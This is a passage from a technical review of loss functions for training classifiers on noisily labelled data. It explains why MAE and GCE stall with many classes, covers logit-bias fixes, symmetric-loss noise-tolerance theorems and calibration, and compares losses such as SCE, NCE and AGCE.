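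Both remedies had problems on CIFAR-100. In the replication, ordinary clipping reached only 23.5% accuracy with correct labels, against 75.4% for cross-entropy. The partly linear loss with τ = 10 reached 60.6% and was behind cross-entropy at every noise rate. When Mizrahi and colleagues raised τ to 50, it matched cross-entropy on correct labels but had almost no advantage with 60% noise (26.9% against 26.7%). The number of classes explains the difficulty. A network choosing among 100 classes starts by giving each label a probability of around 0.01, far below the threshold of 0.1 that τ = 10 implies, so nearly every example, correctly labelled or not, starts on the part of the loss where the gradient is small.

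### Why many classes make a robust loss stall

An untrained network has no information about which class is correct, so with K classes it assigns each example's label a probability of 1/K on average. When K is large, a loss that gives little weight to examples with implausible labels therefore gives little weight to every example at the start of training.

| Number of classes | Starting p | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
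|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.0079 | 0.0010 |

With 1,000 classes, MAE's gradient on a correctly labelled image is about a thousandth of cross-entropy's. For a typical image, it is even smaller than the table suggests. Ou and Zhang estimate the average starting margin, a measure of how far the labelled class's score is ahead of the others, for randomly drawn scores. Their formula implies a label probability of about 0.0006 for a typical image with 1,000 classes, while a few images with higher probabilities raise the average to 0.001.

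Ou and Zhang tested this consequence on correct labels, to rule out any effect of label noise. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with MAE fitted 98.67% of the training labels and reached 91.93% test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it fitted only 10.32% and reached 9.85% test accuracy. The same network trained with cross-entropy fitted more than 99.9% of the labels on both datasets, so it was large enough to fit them. They also estimated that, averaged over the whole run on CIFAR-100, MAE gave the training examples about 300 times less weight than cross-entropy did.

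Raising the learning rate to make up for MAE's small starting gradient would probably make training unstable as soon as the network began to learn. With 1,000 classes, a thousandfold increase would have the same effect as raising the starting gradient to about 1, but the gradient of an example with a label probability of 0.5 would effectively rise to 250.

With ten classes, MAE's starting gradient is a tenth of cross-entropy's, which slows learning but doesn't necessarily stop it. This is consistent with the conflicting CIFAR-10 results, where MAE matched cross-entropy in one study and stayed at chance level in another.

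### Adding a bias to the labelled class's score

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2025), in *Enhancing Noise-Robust Losses for Large-Scale Noisy Data Learning*, compared losses on WebVision, whose 1,000 classes and web-search labels make it a more realistic test than CIFAR. They trained a large network, Wide-ResNet-101, on a little over a million of its images. Cross-entropy reached 62.55% accuracy on the validation images. GCE with q = 0.7, a setting that works well on CIFAR, reached 13.28%. A combination of MAE and a normalised variant of cross-entropy, also successful on CIFAR, reached 1.04%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. They ran each of the failing losses only once, but gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

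To fix this, they add a fixed number, the logit bias ε, to the score of the labelled class during training, which raises the label probability into the range where the gradient is large. They choose ε so that the average label probability in an untrained network is 0.15, which makes ε 0.5 for 10 classes, 3.0 for 100 and 5.2 for 1,000.

If all 1,000 classes start with equal scores, adding 5.2 to one score multiplies its exponential by about 181, so its probability becomes 181/(181 + 999), or 0.15. MAE's gradient then rises from 0.001 to about 0.13.

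With this bias, MAE reached 58.72% on WebVision. But the network had come to rely on the bias, and its predictions became less confident when Staats and colleagues removed it for testing. They therefore varied it during training. The longer version of their paper reports that the bias fell in steps from 5.2 to 2.3 in each of three 66-epoch cycles. MAE then reached 62.70%, level with cross-entropy, and the same schedule raised GCE to 62.03%.

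GCE also recovered without any bias. With q = 0.48 it reached 64.85%, the best result in the comparison. Staats and colleagues calculated that, when the labelled class has an average score, this q gives the same starting gradient with 1,000 classes as q = 0.7 does with 100. Both repairs changed little besides the starting gradient, so their success is good evidence that the small starting gradient caused the failures.

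Their CIFAR-100 results show a drawback of the bias. The columns give test accuracy after they replaced a share of the training labels at random.

| Loss | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.88 | 63.07 | 46.46 | 24.69 |
| MAE | 6.84 | 4.93 | 2.54 | 1.67 |
| MAE, bias 1.5 | 74.81 | 68.30 | 55.71 | 35.51 |
| MAE, bias 3.0 | 76.49 | 61.13 | 44.20 | 26.45 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 73.90 | 69.37 | 61.15 | 41.52 |

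With a bias of 3.0, the value Staats and colleagues' method recommends for 100 classes, MAE slightly beat cross-entropy on correct labels but lost nearly all its robustness to noise. A bias of 1.5 scored less than two points lower on correct labels and did far better under noise. The bias applies to wrong labels as well as right ones. If the network gives a wrong label a probability of 0.01, a bias of 3.0 raises this to about 0.17 during training, which increases the MAE gradient about fourteenfold, from 0.0099 to 0.14. Staats and colleagues acknowledge that their formula tends to recommend too large a bias.

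On CIFAR-10 there was almost no trade-off. Adding a bias of 0.5 raised the accuracy of MAE from 84.90% to 91.27% with correct labels, and from 74.08% to 87.33% with 40% of the labels replaced. With few classes, a small bias is enough to start learning but has little effect on the fitting of labels that the network has come to give low probability.

### Sign-language recognition with 2,731 classes

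Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, used even more classes. They trained networks to recognise 2,731 American Sign Language signs in a collection of 83,399 videos, after giving up to 20% of the training videos a random wrong label. With this many classes, a network starts by giving each label a probability of about 0.0004. GCE's gradient is then about 0.45 for q = 0.1, 0.04 for q = 0.4 and 0.004 for q = 0.7. Shitara and Ochiai left out q = 1, which is MAE, because they expected it not to learn.

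The table gives test accuracy for ST-GCN, a network that works from the positions of the signer's joints.

| Wrong labels | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.1 | GCE, q = 0.4 | GCE, q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.84 | 55.64 | 54.02 | 52.69 |
| 10% | 45.12 | 56.15 | 50.53 | 36.83 |
| 20% | 35.35 | 29.41 | 54.29 | 40.55 |

In Shitara and Ochiai's interpretation, a large q makes the early gradient too small, and a small q leaves the loss so close to cross-entropy that the network fits the wrong labels. The first row supports the claim about large q, since accuracy falls steadily as q rises. The other rows are harder to trust because each figure comes from one run. For example, accuracy with q = 0.7 rises when the share of wrong labels doubles, and q = 0.1 falls from the best result to the worst. When they repeated GCE with q = 0.4 at 20% noise three times, accuracy ranged from 43.7% to 51.1%,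 whereas cross-entropy's varied by less than a point.

The best q also changed with the network. SPOTER is a transformer that uses the same joint positions. At 20% noise, it did not converge with q = 0.4, and q = 0.1 gave 41.60%, compared with 35.06% for cross-entropy.

GCE with q = 0.7 still learned a good deal here, reaching 52.69% on correct labels. Its starting gradient was half as large as in the WebVision experiment where it failed, so the starting gradient alone doesn't determine the outcome. The optimiser probably matters too, since some optimisers rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients, which can partly make up for a gradient that is small everywhere.

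A second experiment by Shitara and Ochiai shows that a loss's overall gradient size can also make it look more robust than it is. To a model that transcribes continuous signing, they added an extra classifier that learned the sign in each video frame from automatically assigned labels, many of them wrong near the boundaries between signs. At the same loss weight, the error rate was 26.7% with cross-entropy in the extra classifier and 23.9% with GCE. But with 1,296 classes, cross-entropy's starting gradient was about 150 times as large as GCE's (0.999 against 0.0066). When they lowered the weight on cross-entropy to match GCE's starting gradient, its error rate fell to 24.8%. About two thirds of GCE's apparent advantage therefore came from its smaller gradient. This comparison rests on single runs too.

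### When the untrained network favours one class

The starting value of 1/K assumes that an untrained network spreads its probability fairly evenly, but some networks don't. Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, in *Effects of Initialization Biases on Deep Neural Network Training Dynamics*, found that a randomly initialized ResNet-50 gave one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a probability near 1 for almost every image. They tested how this bias affects two losses they had designed to resist wrong labels.

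The Piecewise-zero loss equals cross-entropy when p is above a cutoff c and is zero otherwise, so an image with a label probability below the cutoff has no effect on training. The Blurry loss is −p^γ log p, where γ (gamma) is a setting. Its gradient changes sign when p falls below e^(−1/γ), so training then lowers the score of the given label. This experiment uses γ = 0.7, which puts the sign change at p = 0.24.

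With all three losses, the bias shrank within the first epoch, until every class had an average probability of about 0.1. The losses then diverged:

- Cross-entropy raised the label probabilities of all ten classes together, and accuracy rose with them.
- The Blurry loss did the same more slowly.
- The Piecewise-zero loss, with a cutoff of 0.1, never recovered. The favoured class stayed slightly above the others, so its images supplied nearly all the gradient. Its probability climbed again while the rest fell, and the network classified that class perfectly and the others poorly.

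It is surprising that the Blurry loss makes even slow progress, because a label probability of 0.1 is below the point where its gradient changes sign. Most correct labels should have pushed the network the wrong way at first. Pellegrino and colleagues suggest that images with higher label probabilities, even from a single class, may be enough to improve the network for all classes.

In the comparison by Majumdar and colleagues, some classifiers predicted the same class for every image, and the bias may also explain some of these cases. If a network gives one class a probability of 0.99 on every image, the MAE gradient is about 0.01 for images from that class and even smaller for images from other classes. The cross-entropy gradient is close to 1 for those images and soon corrects the imbalance.

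The Piecewise-zero loss failed in a deliberately harsh test. Its designers normally train with cross-entropy first and switch to the new loss once the predicted probabilities are informative, and Pellegrino and colleagues found that a single epoch of cross-entropy worked best. With that warm-up, they used the loss to find mislabelled images in CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of wrong labels found with the share of flagged labels that were wrong. The Piecewise-zero loss scored 0.801, GCE 0.800 and cross-entropy 0.712, so removing implausible examples entirely worked about as well as giving them a small weight, as GCE does. The best cutoff was 0.02, compared with 0.10 for CIFAR-10 at the same noise rate, so this loss too needs a different setting when the number of classes changes.

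## Losses whose best solution is unchanged by label noise

MAE's small gradient on implausible labels explains why a network can leave wrong labels unfitted during training. Ghosh and colleagues make a separate argument for MAE, about the solution training would reach with unlimited data. They prove that, under symmetric noise, the classifier with the lowest MAE on noisy labels also has the lowest MAE on correct labels.

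The proof concerns population risk, the expected loss over the whole data distribution, rather than the average loss over a finite training set. Clean risk is the population risk computed with the true labels, and noisy risk is the population risk computed after noise has changed some of them. Manwani and Sastry call a loss noise-tolerant if minimising the noisy risk gives a classifier that is as accurate on the true labels as the one that minimises the clean risk. This is guaranteed if the same classifier minimises both risks.

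### The symmetry condition

A loss is symmetric if, for any prediction, its values for all K possible labels add up to the same constant C:

L(label 1) + L(label 2) + … + L(label K) = C.

MAE satisfies this condition because the probabilities add up to 1, so the K values of 1 − p add up to K − 1. The 0-1 loss satisfies it too, because any prediction is right for one label and wrong for the other K − 1. The table gives the sums for two predictions with ten classes.

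| Loss | Every class at 0.1 | One class at 0.91, the rest at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 9 | 9 |
| Squared error | 9 | 16.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 23.0 | 41.5 |

Summed over all K possible labels, squared error always lies between K − 1 and 2K − 2, while cross-entropy has no upper limit. Ghosh and colleagues therefore expect squared error to be more robust than cross-entropy.

With three or more classes, MAE is the only continuous symmetric loss that depends on the label probability alone, apart from rescaling and adding a constant. Symmetry requires that moving probability from one class to another, with the rest held fixed, leaves the sum of the losses over all possible labels unchanged, and only a linear function of the probability does this. Any other symmetric loss must also use the probabilities of the other classes. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) describes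 the symmetry condition as overly strict and attributes the difficulty of training with symmetric losses to this strictness.

### Deriving the theorem

Take any input with true label y and any prediction for it. Symmetric noise keeps the label y with probability 1 − η and changes it to each of the other classes with probability η/(K − 1). The expected loss on the noisy label is

(1 − η) × L(y) + η/(K − 1) × (the sum of the losses for the other labels).

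If the loss is symmetric, the losses for the other labels add up to C − L(y). Substituting this and collecting the terms in L(y) gives

(1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × L(y) + ηC/(K − 1).

Neither the multiplier nor the added constant depends on the input or the prediction, so averaging over all inputs gives

noisy risk = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) × clean risk + ηC/(K − 1).

When η is below (K − 1)/K, the multiplier is positive, so a classifier with a lower clean risk also has a lower noisy risk, and the same classifier minimises both. This is true for any data distribution and any set of candidate classifiers, even if none of them is perfect. For the 0-1 loss with two classes, C is 1 and the formula becomes η + (1 − 2η)R, the relation between noisy and true error given in the first section.

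*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes symmetric noise as replacing some labels with a class drawn at random from all K, including the true one. The multiplier is the share of labels that are not redrawn. At the limit of (K − 1)/K, the noise redraws every label, so the labels contain no information about the true classes.

With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the noise redraws 44.4% of labels and leaves 55.6% alone. For MAE, C is 9, so

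noisy risk = 0.556 × clean risk + 0.4.

A classifier that gives the true class a probability of 1 on every input has a clean risk of 0 and a noisy risk of 0.4. One that gives every class a probability of 0.1 has clean and noisy risks of 0.9. No classifier can have a noisy risk below 0.4, so even the best solution fits the noisy labels incompletely, with an error of 40% on them.

### Noise that is not symmetric

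The theorem needs extra conditions when the noise rate varies between inputs, even if wrong labels are still spread evenly over the other classes. Each input then has its own multiplier, so the noisy risk gives less weight to mistakes on the noisier inputs.

Manwani and Sastry construct a case in which noise rates that differ between points change the best classifier under the 0-1 loss. They use 16 points in two classes separated by a curve, but allow only straight lines as classifiers. The best line misclassifies two points and a rival misclassifies four, with one point in common. The best line's other mistake is on a point with a noise rate of 12.5%, while the rival's other three are on points with a rate of 40%. With two classes, a mistake on a point with noise rate η has weight 1 − 2η in the noisy risk, so the best line's extra mistake has a weight of 0.75 and the rival's three total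 0.6. The worse classifier therefore has the lower noisy risk.

This cannot happen if some classifier has a clean risk of zero, because reweighting a loss of zero leaves it at zero. If the lowest possible clean risk is ρ > 0, Ghosh and colleagues prove that minimising the noisy risk gives a classifier whose clean risk is at most ρ divided by the smallest multiplier. With ten classes and noise rates of up to 40%, this limit is 1.8ρ. With rates of up to 80%, it is 9ρ, which is a very weak guarantee.

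For asymmetric noise, where some confusions are more common than others, their theorem has three conditions besides symmetry:

- Some classifier has a clean risk of zero.
- The loss is never negative and never exceeds C/(K − 1), which for MAE is its maximum of 1.
- In every class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong label.

Zero clean risk is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose that 55% of the images of a certain blurry type are cats and 45% are dogs, and that annotators label 20% of the cats as dogs but never mislabel a dog. Then 44% of the labels are "cat" and 56% are "dog", so training favours "dog" although most of the animals are cats. This happens even though the correct label is the most common one in each class.

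Ghosh and colleagues also tested asymmetric noise, using randomly generated confusion rates that met the third condition. On MNIST, clean accuracy was 97.1% with MAE and 57.8% with cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, it was 61.4% with MAE, 49.0% with cross-entropy and 62.5% with squared error. They could not tell whether a clean risk of zero was possible on these datasets, so the theorem may not explain the good results. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* notes that the guarantee also extends to a wider class, the asymmetric losses, when correct labels dominate.

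### What two losses learn from the same labels

With three classes, symmetric noise at a rate of 40% gives many identical inputs of class A the label A 60% of the time and the labels B and C 20% of the time each. The table shows the expected loss for four predictions.

| Probabilities for A, B and C | Cross-entropy | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.099 | 0.667 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | **0.950** | 0.560 |
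| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.262 | 0.440 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | **0.400** |

Suppose an input is labeled A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probabilities match these shares. The expected MAE is 1 − (0.6 × the probability of A + 0.2 × that of B + 0.2 × that of C), so moving probability from B or C to A lowers it, and it is lowest when A has probability 1. Both solutions predict class A.

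A loss is Fisher consistent if, for any label shares, minimising its expected value leads to predicting the most common class. It is proper if predicting the exact shares minimises the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. Cross-entropy and squared error are strictly proper. MAE is Fisher consistent but not proper. Ghosh and colleagues correctly conclude that minimising MAE leads to the right class, but their proof wrongly takes the exact label shares as the unique minimiser of the expected loss. The minimiser is full confidence in the most common class.

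### Cross-entropy has the right best solution too

Cross-entropy also picks the right class in the 60/20/20 example, although it is not symmetric. This is a problem for the usual explanation of MAE's robustness.

Toner proves this for any Fisher-consistent loss under class-preserving noise. A classifier that reaches the lowest possible noisy risk for such a loss predicts the most common noisy label at every input. Because the noise is class-preserving, that label is also the most likely true class, so no classifier is more accurate on clean data. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) contains a similar proof for symmetric noise below (K − 1)/K, covering a family of training objectives that includes cross-entropy. It disputes earlier descriptions of cross-entropy as not robust.

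Class-preserving noise is common in experiments on robust losses. Toner reviewed 211 experiments in 11 papers and judged that the noise was class-preserving in all but three, which came from one paper that changed 60% of the labels in the affected classes. When labels flip between pairs of classes at a rate of 40%, the noise is class-preserving if the most likely class at each input is at least three times as likely as the next. Toner argues that standard image datasets easily meet this condition. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers reach 99.5% test accuracy, so the most likely class must have an average probability of at least about 0.995. A few images could still be ambiguous despite this high average, and Toner acknowledges that researchers' reuse of the same test sets may have inflated the accuracy figures.

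The theorem for symmetric losses is still stronger in one respect, because it applies to any set of classifiers, whereas Toner's lemma assumes that the classifier can produce any probabilities at any input. When that assumption doesn't hold, other losses can fail even with unlimited data, as Menon and colleagues proved for linear classifiers trained with gradient clipping.

A loss that is not symmetric can still be noise-tolerant for a restricted set of classifiers. Manwani and Sastry prove this for linear classifiers trained with squared error on the raw score, with targets of 1 and −1. If every label has the same probability η of being flipped, the average target and the best score are both multiplied by 1 − 2η. At a noise rate of 40%, a score of 1 becomes 0.2 and a score of −1 becomes −0.2, so every prediction stays the same. When the noise rate varies between inputs, the scores no longer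 shrink by the same factor, and predictions can change.

Deep networks are flexible enough that the restriction matters much less, so Toner concludes that cross-entropy usually fails because the network overfits a finite set of noisy labels. Results from loss corrections, which adjust the loss using known or estimated noise rates, also support this conclusion, since the correction with the stronger guarantee usually performs worse in practice. Toner later says this explanation is probably too simple, because a correction might also help a network fit the true labels first or learn from fewer examples.

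### Noise-tolerant losses are rare

Toner also asks which kinds of noise allow a noise-tolerant loss, using a stricter definition of noise tolerance than Manwani and Sastry's. Under this definition, the noisy risk must rise with the clean risk for every classifier and every data distribution. This requires that, for each true label, the loss averaged over the noise equal the clean loss times a positive constant, plus a number that doesn't depend on the prediction. For symmetric noise, this reduces to the symmetry condition.

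Toner proves that for any other noise that depends only on the true class, no loss is both noise-tolerant in this sense and Fisher consistent. Such noise changes the most common label for some inputs, like the blurred cats above. A noise-tolerant loss has the same best prediction before and after the noise, so for those inputs its best prediction can't match the most common label in both cases.

Toner works out the drawback of this with two classes. Suppose annotators label a cat "dog" with probability a and a dog "cat" with probability 2a. Let q be the predicted probability of "cat", and let the loss be 1 − q when the label is "cat" and 2q when it is "dog". The noisy risk is then (1 − 3a) times the clean risk plus 2a, so the loss is noise-tolerant for any a below one third, and using it requires knowing only the ratio of the two error rates. But minimising the loss gives "cat" only when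 more than two thirds of the true labels are "cat", which is the wrong answer for an input that is a cat 60% of the time. The loss works well only if nearly every image is clearly a cat or clearly a dog.

Toner finds that, with more than two classes, a useful noise-tolerant loss can exist only if each label is equally likely to be wrongly given to examples of every other class. For example, the chance of being mislabelled "dog" must be the same for cats as for fish. No such loss exists if noise rates vary with the input. These results rest on a conjecture that Toner has proved only for three classes. If it is true, no useful loss is noise-tolerant in this strict sense for the uneven human errors in CIFAR-10N. Ghosh and colleagues' results for uneven noise don't conflict with this, because they concern only the best classifier and assume that it has a clean risk of zero.

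### Accurate classes, unreliable probabilities

Noise tolerance concerns which class the network picks, so the network's probabilities can still be badly wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so predictions made with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Olmin and Lindsten (2022), in *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels*, prove that a loss whose best solution is unaffected by noise can never be strictly proper. A strictly proper loss is minimized only by predicting the label shares, and noise changes those shares.

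They also prove that minimising a symmetric loss does not in general give a calibrated classifier. If the clean labels of an input are 60% A and 40% B, the best prediction under MAE is A with a probability of 1, which is wrong 40% of the time. Training with cross-entropy on noisy labels instead makes the network underconfident. In the 60/20/20 example, it learns to give A a probability of 0.6 even if all of those inputs truly belong to A.

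In a small test on two-dimensional data, Olmin and Lindsten trained a network with early stopping, once on clean labels and once with 20% of the labels flipped. Accuracy on clean test data was 99.2% after training on clean labels and 98.4% after training on flipped ones, but the second network was clearly less certain. If the noise rate is known, simple arithmetic can undo this effect. For example, subtracting 0.2 from each of the shares 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and dividing by 0.4 gives 1, 0 and 0. Forward correction builds this step into training by applying the noise rates to the network's predictions before computing the loss.

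### From unlimited data to a training set

The theorem's best classifier is generally not the one with the lowest training loss. If 40% of the training labels are wrong, a network that gives every image its true class with full confidence has an MAE training loss of 0.4. A network that memorises every given label has a training loss of zero, so minimising the training loss favours memorisation, even though MAE is symmetric.

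Ghosh and colleagues extend their result to finite samples, but only for sets of classifiers with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points a set can label in every possible way. The guarantee becomes useful when the number of examples is much larger than this dimension.

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, give a more detailed bound for training that ignores the noise and minimises the error on the given labels. They define the relative signal strength at an input as the smallest ratio, across rival classes, of the most common class's lead in the noisy labels to its lead in the clean labels. If the noise changes the most common class, the strength is zero. For symmetric noise, the strength equals the multiplier in Ghosh and colleagues' theorem, which is 0.556 in the example with ten classes.

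Let κ be a chosen level of signal strength, ε the share of inputs that fall below it, n the number of examples and V the multi-class version of the VC dimension. The expected error beyond the lowest possible is then, apart from logarithmic factors, at most about

ε + (1/κ) × √(V/n).

With κ at 0.556, the second term is 1.8 times as large as with clean labels, and shrinking it to its clean-label size takes about 3.2 times as many examples. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method that learns only from the noisy labels can do much better in the worst case. For a network that can memorise 50,000 random labels, V is probably at least n, in which case the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

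A less flexible classifier should therefore do well without any robust loss. Zhu and colleagues ignored the noise and fitted a linear classifier to features that a network had learned without labels. Their classifier achieved the best results at the time on the CIFAR-N benchmark. This fits Toner's view that overfitting is the main problem, although good features may explain part of the success.

Olmin and Lindsten tested whether MAE prevents memorisation. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 500 units on MNIST with 30% or 50% symmetric noise. With cross-entropy, training accuracy on the noisy labels came close to 100% within 500 epochs, while accuracy on clean test data fell. With MAE and random initialisation, test accuracy stayed high. They then trained with MAE again, starting from the weights reached after 500 epochs of cross-entropy. These networks overfitted much as the cross-entropy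 networks had, and reached a lower MAE training loss than the randomly initialised networks.

As Olmin and Lindsten point out, the networks that started at random must therefore have been stuck well above the lowest training loss. This is plausible because MAE's gradient is as small for a wrong label that the network has not begun to fit (p = 0.001) as for one it has already memorised (p = 0.999). In this experiment, MAE's robustness depended on training failing to minimise the loss, whereas the theorem describes a classifier that does minimise it. The test used one small network on an easy dataset, but a single case is enough to show that a symmetric loss doesn't prevent memorisation.

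The population result is more useful for noisy data that the network has not trained on. A network's mistakes on new examples don't depend on which of their labels the noise changed. Under symmetric noise, ranking classifiers by their error on a large held-out noisy set therefore gives the right order, whatever loss they were trained with. Toner used this to decide when to stop training, by tracking accuracy on held-out noisy labels. With this method, cross-entropy reached 88.4% clean accuracy on noisy MNIST and 59.5% on noisy CIFAR-10, compared with 34.2% and 37.2% at the end of full training. The loss and the kind of noise were the same in each comparison, so the differences can't be explained by cross-entropy having an unsuitable best solution.

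## Loss families between cross-entropy and mean absolute error

A classifier trained with cross-entropy fits nearly every label it is given, while one trained with MAE can leave correct labels unfitted along with the wrong ones. Many losses lie between the two, and most have one or two parameters that move them closer to cross-entropy or MAE. The best setting depends on the noise rate, which is usually unknown, so the newest losses are designed to have it learned during training or to be less sensitive to it.

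### Generalised cross-entropy under four parameters

Zhang and Sabuncu introduced GCE, (1 − p^q)/q, in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. Its maximum is 1/q, which is 1.43 for q = 0.7 and grows without limit as q approaches 0. With ten classes and q = 0.7, the losses for all labels sum to between 11.4 and 12.9, so GCE comes close to the symmetry condition without meeting it.

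Zhang and Sabuncu prove a corresponding limit on the damage from symmetric noise. The classifier with the lowest noisy risk has a clean risk that exceeds the lowest possible one by at most

η(K^(1−q) − 1) / (q(K − 1 − ηK)).

With ten classes and 40% noise, this is 0.35 for q = 0.5, 0.11 for q = 0.7 and 0 for MAE.

Other researchers use the same formula with a different parameter, which makes papers hard to compare. Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*, call it α-loss. da Costa and Modenesi (2026), in *Perspectives on Tsallis Statistics for Artificial Intelligence*, present it as a cross-entropy built on Tsallis entropy, which comes from physics and generalises ordinary entropy. The Tsallis parameter is also called q, but raising it moves the loss towards cross-entropy rather than away from it.

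| Name | Parameter in terms of GCE's q | Cross-entropy | GCE, q = 0.7 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCE | q | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Tsallis cross-entropy | 1 − q | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| α-loss | 1/(1 − q) | 1 | 3.33 | infinite |
| β form, used for minimax GCE | 1/q | infinite | 1.43 | 1 |

The α form makes it easy to calculate what a network would predict with unlimited data. Sypherd and colleagues prove that the best prediction is each label's share raised to the power α, rescaled to add up to 1. For the input in the previous section with labels split 60/20/20, the predicted probability of the most common class is 0.6 under cross-entropy, 0.82 for q = 0.5, 0.95 for q = 0.7 and 1 under MAE.

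Zhang and Sabuncu measured the effect of q by training a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. With correct labels, raising q slowed learning and lowered accuracy. With wrong labels, it delayed overfitting, and above a certain q the network finished training without overfitting. With 20% noise, q = 0.8 was enough, and noisier data needed a higher value. At 40% noise, they also tracked the average probability that the network assigned to the wrong labels. Under cross-entropy, this probability stayed low at first and then rose quickly, while with q = 0.7 it remained much lower.

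They chose q = 0.7. With 60% symmetric noise, GCE reached 82.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 74.1% for cross-entropy and 64.2% for MAE. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 53.2%, 37.4% and 7.7%. These results are from the epoch with the best validation accuracy, so they don't show any later decline. In another experiment, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels wrong, GCE scored 64.8% after the last of 100 epochs. This was only slightly above cross-entropy's 62.4% and well below MAE's 74.3%, so the network had probably fitted many of the wrong labels by the end.

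A truncated version of GCE reached 79.1% in that experiment. Its loss is constant when p is 0.5 or less, so images in that range have no effect on training. Because most labels start below this threshold, Zhang and Sabuncu first train with ordinary GCE on all the images, then drop those with implausible labels and update the selection every ten epochs.

The training loss is a poor guide for choosing q. Sypherd and colleagues note that, for any fixed label probability, the loss falls as α rises, so choosing α to minimise the training loss would favour the MAE end whatever the noise rate. Da Costa and Modenesi also found that minimising over the weights and the loss parameter together did not work, so they chose the parameter on a small, correctly labelled validation set. They trained a small network on a three-class problem at label corruption rates of 0%, 20% and 40%. The chosen values, converted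 to GCE's q, were 0.67, 0.83 and 0.92 respectively. Accuracy was higher than with cross-entropy by 8.1 points at 20% corruption and 11.6 points at 40%. Without corruption, accuracy hardly depended on the parameter.

### Symmetric cross-entropy and normalised losses

Instead of one formula that moves between cross-entropy and MAE, symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds the two. Its second term, reverse cross-entropy, swaps the roles of the label and the prediction. This requires the logarithm of zero, which SCE replaces with a constant such as −6. Kurucu, Kumbasar and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, point out that reverse cross-entropy is then a multiple of MAE, so that

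SCE = −a log p + 6b(1 − p),

where a and b are weights. Despite its name, SCE does not satisfy the symmetry condition and has no maximum. Its gradient on the labelled class's score is (1 − p)(a + 6bp), which approaches a as p falls to zero. The weight a therefore sets how hard an implausible label keeps pushing on the network.

Hu and Ma compared SCE with many other losses in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, SCE scored 61.1% against 38.8% for cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100, SCE was no better than cross-entropy, scoring 38.8% against 40.0% at 40% noise. The gap was also about a point or less in two other comparisons, so the weights used for CIFAR-100 seem to let the cross-entropy term dominate.

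Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a way to make any loss symmetric. They divide the loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all possible labels, so the results always add up to 1. Normalised cross-entropy (NCE) is

NCE = log p / (the sum of the logarithms of all K probabilities).

NCE is robust to wrong labels, but networks trained with it learn poorly. With correct labels, Hu and Ma measured accuracies of 75.2% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on CIFAR-100 for NCE, compared with 90.4% and 71.4% for cross-entropy. This is partly because the network can lower NCE without raising the probability of the given label. If ten classes each have probability 0.1, the loss is 0.1. If the given label stays at 0.1 while one wrong class rises to 0.82 and the other eight fall to 0.01 each, the loss drops to 0.059.

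Ma and colleagues combine two robust losses to fix the underfitting. They call a loss active if its formula involves only the labelled class, like cross-entropy, and passive if it also explicitly lowers the probabilities of other classes, like MAE. An active-passive loss is a weighted sum of one of each, such as NCE plus reverse cross-entropy (NCE+RCE). This distinction between cross-entropy and MAE depends on how the formula is written, because with softmax the MAE can be written as 1 − p, which involves only the labelled class. NCE+RCE still reached 68.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with correct labels and 47.0% with 60% symmetric noise, compared with 23.0% for cross-entropy at that noise level. However, the two weights need tuning for each dataset.

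*Active Negative Loss* (2024) replaces MAE in this combination with a passive loss built from cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 with correct labels, its cross-entropy version (ANL-CE) scored 70.4% in Hu and Ma's comparison, about one percentage point below cross-entropy alone.

### Asymmetric losses

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, relax the symmetry condition. They call a loss asymmetric if, whenever one label is more common than every other, the best prediction gives that label a probability of 1. Label noise then doesn't change the best prediction as long as the true class remains the most common label. Symmetric losses are a special case.

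For a loss that depends only on the label probability, it is enough to compare slopes. Suppose the true label makes up 60% of the labels for an input and the next most common one 20%, a ratio of 3. If the loss's steepest slope with respect to p is no more than three times its shallowest, moving probability to the most common label never raises the expected loss. GCE fails this test for every q below 1, because its slope becomes infinite as p approaches zero. Zhou and colleagues' asymmetric GCE (AGCE) replaces p with a + p, where a is positive:

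AGCE = ((a + 1)^q − (a + p)^q)/q.

With a = 1 and q = 0.5, the steepest slope is 1.41 times the shallowest, well within the limit of 3. Another member of the family, the asymmetric unhinged loss (AUL), uses powers of a − p with a above 1.

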